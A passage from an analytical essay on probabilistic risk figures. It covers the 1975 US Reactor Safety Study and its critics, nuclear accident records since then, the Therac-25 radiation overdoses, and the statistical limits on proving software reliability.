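Honeycutt had a better reason for withholding the number than the Apollo administrator did, because he doubted the figure and was not only worried about public reaction. NASA had previously been more willing to give a figure. Wattles, in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* (2026), reports that it gave a 1-in-125 chance of losing the capsule on Artemis I, the rocket's uncrewed first flight.

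Despite the refusal, reporters printed figures that Honeycutt had mentioned. He said that new rockets have failed on about half of their first flights, and that a programme flying regularly might expect to fail about 1 time in 50 on its next few. Artemis II, he said, was "probably not 1 in 50" and "probably not 1 in 2" either. Those figures differ 25-fold, and they describe the chance of the mission not going as planned, which is much higher than the chance of the crew dying. An estimate of crew loss with its range and main assumptions, like the one Hamlin and colleagues published for the Shuttle, would have been more informative to the public. The four astronauts were better informed because they followed the review remotely from Houston and heard how managers had assessed the capsule's heat shield, which had come back from Artemis I with unexpected cracks and divots.

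## The 1975 US reactor safety study and the withdrawal of its summary

In the early 1970s the US government spent three years and about four million dollars estimating how likely a serious accident was at a nuclear power plant. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor. People also call it WASH-1400, its document number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen of MIT. In 1979 the Commission disowned the study's summary and its overall risk figure but kept the method, whereas NASA had given up such calculations because of a bad number.

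Earlier figures for reactor accidents were little more than opinions. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory report that estimated a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled some experts and put the chance of such an accident at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability.

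### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in it continue to decay. If nothing carries the heat away, the core melts, and a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel. By 1975, US commercial reactors of the usual water-cooled types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. From that record, one could conclude with 99 percent confidence only that the chance of a core melt was below about 1 in 43 per reactor per year. To support a lower figure, Rasmussen's team had to estimate the chance from the failures of individual parts.

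The Reactor Safety Study began with event trees, which start from something going wrong, such as a large pipe breaking, and follow what could happen next. The analyst asks whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactivity from the air work, and whether the containment building holds. Each question has two answers, so four questions give 16 paths. The analyst can cross out many of these, because none of the other systems can run without electricity. The probability of a remaining path is the chance of the pipe break multiplied by the chance of each failure along the way.

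Whole safety systems seldom fail, so there were few records to take those chances from. The team estimated most of the chances with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In the study's illustration, the safety systems lose power if they lose either the alternating current that drives the pumps or the direct current that runs the controls. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two chances instead of adding them. The team continued downwards until they reached pumps, valves and human errors for which they could find failure rates, many of them from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants. They considered most of these rates uncertain, with the top of the range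 10 or 100 times the bottom.

### One accident worked through

One of the more important sequences starts when a plant loses its connection to the grid. Experience suggested that this happened about once every five years. It also knocks out the normal way of removing heat, so the plant depends on a backup called auxiliary feedwater, which the team expected to fail 1.5 times in 10,000 in these conditions. If the grid comes back within about an hour, the normal system can take over again, but there was a 1 in 5 chance that it would not. The core melts if all three things go wrong:

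0.2 per year × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or about 1 in 170,000

The middle number already allows for a dependence. While the grid is working, auxiliary feedwater fails only 4 times in 100,000. Without the grid, its electric pumps need the diesel generators, and at the plant that the team studied, two reactors shared one of the generators, which could serve only one of them at a time. An analyst who missed this connection would have used the lower failure rate:

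0.2 per year × 0.00004 × 0.2 = 0.0000016 per year, or about 1 in 625,000

That is nearly four times too low, although every number in it would be correct in some circumstances.

Another dependence led to a practical improvement. Two valves in a row kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of pipes built for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody would know, and the plant would keep running with only the other valve to prevent a pipe from bursting outside the containment building. The team estimated the chance of this accident at 4 in a million per year, which was a small part of the total chance of a core melt but the main contributor to the chance of a large release. They calculated that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

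### One in 20,000

Adding up all the sequences gave a core-melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. The 1 in 20,000 estimate was 50 times the often-quoted figure of 1 in a million, mainly because of small pipe breaks and "transients", which are events such as a loss of grid power that require the reactor to shut down. Large pipe breaks accounted for only about a tenth of the total.

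Some of the calculation had a validated basis. Two of the plant's safety systems had enough operating experience to check their predicted failure rates, and the predictions were within about a factor of two. A British reliability group reported that its own predictions for some 50 system elements had come within a factor of four. But nobody could check the total this way. It would take about 92,000 reactor-years without a core melt to support a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year with 99 percent confidence. Rasmussen's team pointed to almost 2,000 accident-free reactor-years, including those of military reactors. At the same confidence level, that record supports a probability of about 1 in 430, assuming naval reactors are a fair guide to commercial ones.

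### The executive summary

The study came with a 12-page executive summary, mostly in the form of questions and answers for readers who knew little about reactors. One question is whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb. (It can't.) The summary also has a table of how often various hazards in the US would kill large numbers of people, including these:

| Hazard | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
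|---|---|---|
| Plane crashes | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fires | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Hurricanes | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquakes | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorites | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |
| 100 nuclear reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |

The famous comparison with meteorites has two problems. First, many of the rates for ordinary disasters come from historical records, while the reactor rates come from a long calculation about events that had never happened. The summary mentions this, but a reader who looks only at the table would think all the rows were equally well founded.

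The table also counts only people who die soon after the accident, and radiation kills mostly through cancer, years later. According to the summary, the chance of an accident with 10 or more early deaths was 1 in 3 million per reactor per year. For an accident three times as likely, at 1 in a million, a separate table gives 170 extra cancers a year, which would be about 5,000 over 30 years. Rasmussen's team argued that they had no comparable figures for the delayed effects of fires and earthquakes. That is a fair reason for leaving cancer out of the comparison, but not for making the comparison so prominent.

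The summary's error band was easy to miss. The probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way, according to notes under the charts, but the answer to "How likely is a core melt accident?" is 1 in 20,000, with no range. By the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own later account, some officials had wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, and the summary's assurance "belied its underlying uncertainty."

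The study's results were soon applied to reactors it had not covered. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, from a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, reports that Canada's reactor developer and Ontario's electricity company both cited the study at a public inquiry as essential evidence about the risks of Canadian reactors. Rasmussen's team had analysed two American reactors, whose designs differed from the Canadian ones. This supports Graydon and Holloway's worry better than anything they cite, because organisations with plenty of engineers relied on a figure outside the conditions it was calculated for.

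### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the Commission set up an outside panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) said that they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure that the stated error band, a factor of five, was too narrow, but they couldn't say by how much.

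Lewis later explained this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He replied "That's exactly right" when the presenter asked whether he meant that the findings might be right but there was no way of measuring whether they were.

The panel's doubts came partly from how the team had handled dependent failures. Inserting control rods shuts a reactor down, and the team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If a shared cause made all three fail in 1 percent of the cases where one failed, the chance was 1 in a million. The team didn't know which figure was closer to the truth, so they took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues commented that "the degree of arbitrariness in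 this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have given a figure 500 times higher, and the lower bound was absurd to begin with, because nobody believed that the rods were completely independent.

They preferred to start from the operating record. In 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience, a test had once found a reactor whose shutdown system would not have worked. With monthly tests, such a fault would typically go unnoticed for about two weeks. The chance that the system is out of action when needed is then roughly 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000, which was four to five times the study's estimate. This figure rests on a single event, so the evidence is thin, but it comes from real shutdown systems.

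The panel found another bad model in the analysis of a 1975 fire that disabled many safety systems at once at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Four important valves failed after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. The team treated this as a random failure time with an average of five and a half hours, which implied a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next one. They were also unconvinced by the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added little to the overall risk.

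The report was also hard to check. The panel called it "inscrutable", and readers could rarely follow a calculation from start to finish. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of the review, the study's staff sometimes ignored or evaded good criticisms. Readers can refute a number more easily than a verbal claim only if they can see where the number came from.

The panel called the executive summary a poor description of the report. The summary understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of their probabilities, and people had misused it in arguments about nuclear power. It was by far the part that the public and policymakers read most.

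Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more, and sooner. They called event trees and fault trees, combined with good data, the best tool available for estimating accident probabilities. They also reported that plants had already dealt with the valve problem. They complained that the Commission was neglecting the study's most useful result, its finding that transients, small pipe breaks and human error were important contributors to the risk. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

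The nuclear industry defended the total. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by electricity companies, concluded that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal Nuclear Technology. A contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low. But it also found the error bounds too narrow by a factor of 13, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's conclusion about them.

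### What the Commission withdrew

The Commission responded in January 1979 by withdrawing any explicit or implicit endorsement it had given to the executive summary. The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes the Commission as saying that it "does not regard as reliable" the main report's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents."

The Commission withdrew the summary but not the main report, and it did not say that the risk was higher than the study had estimated. Its staff could still use parts of the analysis where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. Opponents of nuclear power have often wrongly described the withdrawal as a rejection of the whole study.

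### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down as intended. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out as it would from a small broken pipe. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

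A transient had turned into a small loss of coolant, and human error had made it much worse. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had accused the Commission of neglecting these three contributors. Readers could have found roughly these problems in the study's list of weaknesses, but not in its summary, which described reactors as about as dangerous as meteorites.

The study did not predict the accident at Three Mile Island in any detail. In the small-break sequences that the team ranked highest, the emergency cooling failed, or the operators failed to switch it over properly when its first supply of water ran out. At Three Mile Island, the cooling worked until the operators turned it down. The team also assumed that a core either melts completely or not at all, and that the containment building would eventually fail after a melt, but half the core melted and the containment held. However,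 the summary said that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant, which was about right.

The accident cast some doubt on the core-melt figure. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. If the true frequency was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1.5 percent, and at the study's upper bound it was about 9 percent. But a count that stops just after an accident makes accidents look more common than they are, so the decades since then are a fairer test.

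### The record since 1975

The study predicted one core melt every 200 years for 100 reactors. US reactors have now accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation. At the predicted rate, the expected number of core melts over that period is 0.25, and one has occurred. If the prediction was right, the chance of at least one was about 22 percent, so the American record alone is only weak evidence against it.

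Including the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted in 2011, changes the comparison. Those were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types that Rasmussen's team had studied. (The Chernobyl reactor was of a very different design.) Water-cooled reactors of these two types have run for something like 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, with four core melts, or about 1 in 3,750 reactor-years. That rate is around five times the study's estimate, which is close to its upper bound and within Benjamin and colleagues' range of four to ten times.

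How strongly this evidence weighs against the study depends on whether the three core melts at Fukushima are counted separately or as one accident. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of four independent core melts in 15,000 reactor-years was less than 1 percent. But the three at Fukushima had the same cause. An earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the diesel generators. If they count as one accident, there have been two, and the chance of two or more was about 17 percent. The statistics therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the estimate was too low. They are consistent with the panel's view that the error band was too narrow.

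Fukushima also resembles the sequence worked through above, because the plant lost grid power and its backup cooling was short of power. Rasmussen's team had found one dependence in that sequence but did not expect a wave to create another. They judged tidal waves unlikely to affect the overall risk because US plants had to meet design requirements for them. A Japanese accident doesn't refute that judgement about American plants, but it does show how much of the total risk can depend on a cause that the analysts have set aside.

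### Ranking weaknesses and certifying totals

*Empires Built on Sand* (2021), by John Downer and M. V. Ramana, argues from this kind of problem that safety assessments cannot establish the extremely low accident rates that regulators attribute to reactors, because no amount of testing or modelling could show that the assessments are accurate enough. This is largely right about the 1975 study's headline figures. The study's best-supported parts were its failure rates for components and individual systems, but the total depended on much more than those rates.

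George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer and later a Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioner, defends quantitative risk assessment in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He argues that a risk assessment should inform decisions alongside traditional safety requirements, such as backup systems and safety margins, and should not decide them alone. On this view, an assessment mainly helps people better understand how a plant could fail and which weaknesses matter most. He also considers peer review essential, an area where the 1975 study had done badly.

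The study supports Apostolakis quite well. It moved attention from large pipe breaks to small ones and uncovered the faulty valve arrangement, and neither result depended on whether the true total was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 4,000. Ranking accident sequences requires less accuracy than certifying a total. If one sequence is estimated to be a hundred times more likely than another, an error of a factor of five in each estimate can't reverse their order.

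But the ranking was unvalidated too, and some of it was probably wrong. The team ranked fires near the bottom until there was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. They then calculated that fires might add about 20 percent to the core-melt frequency, and decided that this was within the uncertainty of their other results. Analysts can rank only the accidents they have listed, and dependent failures can turn an accident that looks negligible into one of the most important. The defence is therefore strongest where the ranking leads to something engineers can check, such as two valves that nobody is testing.

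US regulators now follow something close to Apostolakis's approach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its regulation as "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Under guidance first issued in 1998, a plant's owner can support a proposed change by calculating how much it would raise the core-damage frequency, and the Commission treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. The owner must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and layers of protection. Calculating a change can be easier than calculating a total, because errors that affect the before and after estimates equally cancel out.

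In a later study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also advised readers to treat core-damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per year with caution, because of the remaining uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessment. By then analysts had found kinds of failure that the 1975 team had hardly recognised, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation reviews probabilistic risk assessments as part of a plant's safety case and compares the results with numerical targets. For new plants, the chance of an accident anywhere on the site that would eventually kill 100 or more people should be at most 1 in 100,000 per year, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. Inspectors use these targets together with engineering principles, and meeting the targets does not by itself make a plant acceptable. Inspectors could not tell from operating records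 whether a site had met the objective, because the world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total.

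## Failure rates claimed for software, and the Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, which killed at least two of them. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a government-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors. AECL analysed the machine with a fault tree, as Rasmussen's team had done for reactors, and estimated the probability of computer errors at a few in a billion or less. After one of the overdoses, it also told hospitals that a repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

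The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits and government records because they could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software.

### How software replaced the interlocks

The machine fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam and the electrons went straight into the patient. For deeper tumours, the machine used a much stronger beam and converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position.

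The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam, as well as mechanical interlocks that physically stopped the machine from running when something was out of place. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Some of that software came from the older machines, whose hardware had protected patients from software errors.

In March 1986, in the first of two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, went back to correct it, and started the treatment. She was experienced and typed quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made in that time. One part of the program then set up the beam from the original entry, another moved the turntable to match the correction, and nothing checked that the two agreed.

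The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a radiation dose reading of 6 units out of 202. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within a month.

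The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a University of Chicago centre that used one for teaching, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started, then stopped blowing for months. A physicist there traced the failures to the unusual ways beginners edited their entries. Nobody had received an overdose, because the independent circuits kept the beam off.

### The fault tree

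The fault tree in AECL's March 1983 safety analysis gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10^-11, or 1 in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10^-9, or 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report, and they do not mention a unit, such as per hour or per treatment.

AECL did list its assumptions:

1. Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis."
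2. Software does not wear out.
3. When a computer makes an error, the cause is faulty hardware or a random disturbance, such as electromagnetic noise.

The second assumption is true. The first leaves out the cause of the Tyler accidents, and the third implies that no such cause exists. The numbers might have been right as estimates of how often a hardware fault would make the computer select the wrong mode. But the label on the box covers every way the computer could select the wrong mode, and a reader who skipped the assumptions would have thought the numbers did too.

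On that reading, a rough calculation shows that the figure was far too low. Tyler's machine treated more than 500 patients in two years. If each patient had about 25 treatments, and all eleven Therac-25s were equally busy for three years, they gave about 200,000 treatments. At 4 in a billion per treatment, the chance of at least one wrong-mode error among them would have been about 1 in 1,200. Tyler's machine alone had two such errors within three weeks.

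### "At least five orders of magnitude"

The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement arose from an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The Therac-25 shut down after five seconds and indicated that it had given no dose. The operator entered the command to proceed, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

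AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the three small switches the computer used to locate the turntable, since a single bad signal could make the position ambiguous. It changed the design so that the computer could still read the position if any one switch failed, and added a software check on the switches. It then wrote to hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". But in its final report to the FDA, AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error, because a later accident that looked very similar involved one.

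Nobody outside AECL seems to know how it arrived at the figure. *The Therac-25 Incidents* guesses that AECL multiplied the failure probability of a switch by those of other interlocks. For example, if a switch fails once in 100,000 operations, and an accident used to need one such fault but now needs two at once, the chance of an accident falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, which is exactly five orders of magnitude. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent and that only switches can fail.

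The figure helped persuade staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that their machine had not malfunctioned. In December 1985 a patient there developed red parallel stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff ruled out chemotherapy and suspected slotted trays that they had already thrown away. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not, and the staff recorded the cause as unknown. A year later, after a second overdose at the hospital, its physicist explained why they had not blamed the machine. He quoted AECL's claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude, converted it to "10,000,000 percent", and wrote that with such an improvement "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction."

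The Yakima physicist's account is better evidence than Feynman's suspicion that NASA's figure had misled people, because the physicist named the figure that had misled him. It is still imperfect, because he wrote it after the second overdose, when the hospital had reason to show that it had been misled. He also mentioned the new safety devices, which might have reassured him without any number.

AECL also reassured Yakima in words. In February 1986 it wrote that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the injury, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. In June 1985, before AECL had the figure, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, was severely burned, and the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL told him that this was impossible. The figure therefore reflected confidence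 that AECL already had, and both the figure and the answer to the physicist were wrong.

The figure's effect on regulators is harder to find. The FDA audited the changes after Hamilton, and users then resumed normal operation, but Leveson and Turner do not report that the FDA relied on the figure. Canada's radiation regulator was not satisfied. One of its staff wrote his own analysis, which criticised the software as well as the switches. In November 1985 the regulator told AECL to make the machine end a treatment after certain malfunctions, so that operators could no longer press a key to proceed. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The regulator and the Hamilton clinic's consultant also wanted a device independent of the computer to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

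AECL also suspected the wrong cause. After the first Tyler accident, two of its engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service four days before the second accident. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised with the operator until he could type fast enough to trigger Malfunction 54. AECL reproduced it only after he explained that it depended on typing speed.

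The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and spent the rest of the year asking AECL for more information and further changes, according to *Major event time line*. The second overdose at Yakima came in January 1987, while the FDA and AECL were still arguing. In February AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Leveson and Turner note that this circuit protected patients from a wide range of hardware and software errors, so nobody had to find all the bugs first.

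*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that AECL's later analysis gave every software failure the same rate, 1 in 10,000 hours, based on the machine's past performance. If the 1983 figures were also per hour, this was 25,000 times higher than the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong mode. The later rate may have been about right as an average. If eleven machines had each run for 2,000 hours a year for three years, six overdoses would come to about 1 in 11,000 hours.

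The sidebar compares a single rate for every software error to a single rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. The comparison is fair, but the analysis was still useful. AECL admitted that its results depended on the rate it had chosen, and used the fault trees mainly to see which combinations of failures mattered. It also hired a consultant to read the code. He found no faulty paths in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy, but could not be very confident in such complicated software, so AECL added interlocks for scanning and energy that did not depend on the computer.

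### What a failure rate for software would need

A failure rate for software describes the program together with the way people use it. A program doesn't wear out, and the Tyler bug produced an overdose whenever an operator typed in a certain way. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accept that a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures do too. The same bug could show up three times a week with new students and hardly ever with their teachers.

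The most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long run without failures. Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that failures in different hours are independent. Divide t hours of testing into n short slices. The chance of a failure in each slice is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a run of t hours without failure, set that chance to 5 percent:

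e^(−rt) = 0.05

rt = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

r ≈ 3/t

If the true rate were above 3/t, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/t. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gave the figure of 4,602 demands for the infusion pump's clamp.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy running nonstop | Time with 1,000 copies |
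|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row matters because some critical equipment in civil aircraft must average less than one failure in a billion hours. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a car must drive to show that it is safe. One failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/t to about 4.7/t. If the engineers then fix the bug, they have a new program, and strictly speaking they must start the test again.

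The requirement for aircraft prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to ask what evidence could support such a claim. They also gave a Bayesian version of the bound, which starts with an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as the test goes on. Suppose the assessor knows nothing about the rate and treats every value as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the updated belief has the density t·e^(−rt). To get the chance of surviving another s hours, the assessor averages e^(−rs) over that belief:

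∫ t·e^(−rt) · e^(−rs) dr = t/(t + s), integrating over all r from 0 upwards

A record of t hours without a failure supports only an even chance of another t hours without one. The machine in Tyler ran for two years before its first serious accident, so by this rule its record supported an even chance of two more years without one. An assessor who starts out convinced that the software is excellent can end up with a much higher figure, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief rather than the test.

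Both versions also require test inputs that resemble real use. AECL's engineers could have run the Therac-25 for years without seeing Malfunction 54 if none of them corrected an entry quickly. Faster computers now let engineers build up more hours of testing by running huge numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this has made testing easier, but add that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results recognises every failure.

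Another way to save time might be to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first, on 0.26 percent after two bugs were removed, and on 0.08 percent after three more. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the rate needed for a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. On this estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The estimate also assumes the trend continues far beyond the data.

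Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test for their 1-in-a-billion target takes about 16 months. They doubt many control systems are like this. A reactor shutdown system comes closer than a flight control system, which may process ten inputs a second throughout the flight.

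### Why redundancy does not solve the problem

Engineers often make reliable systems out of less reliable parts by using several parts for the same job. For software, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once.

Butler and Finelli work through an example with three versions of a program, each of which fails on 1 execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is about 3 × (1 in a million)², or 3 in a trillion, because there are three possible pairs. At one execution per second, that is about 1 in 100 million per hour. A team could support the figure for each version with a few weeks of testing, and would then appear to have shown that the system fails hundreds of thousands of times less often than any one version.

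All of this improvement comes from the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli show that without it, the failure probability over an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. To narrow that range, someone has to measure how often two versions fail together. This rate has to be about as low as the rate claimed for the whole system, so measuring it takes about as long as testing the whole system.

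A century of testing might not reveal that two versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the pair actually does so once in 10 million. In 100 years of testing, the testers would have a better than 90 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. They would probably conclude that the versions were independent, and their estimate of the system's failure rate would be hundreds of times too low.

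There is good reason to expect joint failures, because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Each version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about much more reliable software. Experiments can find dependence between unreliable programs, but Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment could establish independence between extremely reliable ones.

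Redundancy with voting may well still make a system safer, but nobody can say by how much. Backup from a different technology is more promising, because whoever designs a simple circuit is unlikely to repeat a programmer's misunderstanding. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether software has to meet such extreme targets. The Therac-20 is a good example of why it might not, because its software had the fatal bug but the only effect was blown fuses.

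### Leaving the number out, or capping it

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Regulators could relax the requirement enough for testing to support it, or give up on measuring whether software meets it.

The aviation industry has largely taken the second course. Its software standard gives no guidance on models that predict reliability because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead follow the practices that the standard requires at each of its levels. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is little hard evidence of how well these practices work. They report that some practitioners they respect are "dead set against" failure probabilities for design faults, seeing them as a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these critics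 still want better practices, and that "better" must mean something like "less likely to lead to accidents", which is a claim about probability.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case. Where they can, in his view, a developer who follows a standard without quantifying reliability may miss an opportunity to reduce the risk.

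Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts failure probabilities for software but limits how low they can be. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its current guidance to inspectors, allows a claim of at best 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the limit is about 3 failures in 10 demands, which gives the system very little credit. To claim a lower probability, the operator has to show that the developers followed good practice throughout, and have an independent team examine the finished software. ONR considers software reliability hard to quantify, so it wants most of this evidence to be non-statistical, though it also highly recommends statistical testing. Unless it states otherwise, it expects failure probabilities to hold with 95 to 99 percent confidence.

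The cap is close to what testing can support. A claim of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, with 95 percent confidence, requires about 30,000 demands without a failure. At ten minutes per simulated demand, one test rig could run them in about seven months. A claim of 1 in 10 million would take the same rig nearly 600 years.

ONR also warns inspectors about operators who get around the cap by claiming a little reliability for each of several low-grade computer systems and multiplying these into a large claim. If a critical function needs several different safety systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR says at least one other should not. Operators have a strong incentive to multiply because targets can be much stricter than the cap. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, a hundred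 times stricter than at Sizewell B. Even two computer systems at the cap, treated as fully independent, would reach only 1 in 100 million.

A cap would have helped the hospital staff at Yakima, because it can expose an implausible claim to someone who doesn't know how the manufacturer calculated it. If the turntable check had counted as a protection system under ONR's rule, the claimed 100,000-fold improvement would have broken the cap even if the old check had failed every time.

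But the cap is also a judgement, and nobody has shown that 1 in 10,000 is the right figure. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed a limit of about this size, though others often credit them with one. They say it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a shutdown system and to the sprawling software of air traffic control. ONR would consider a case for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

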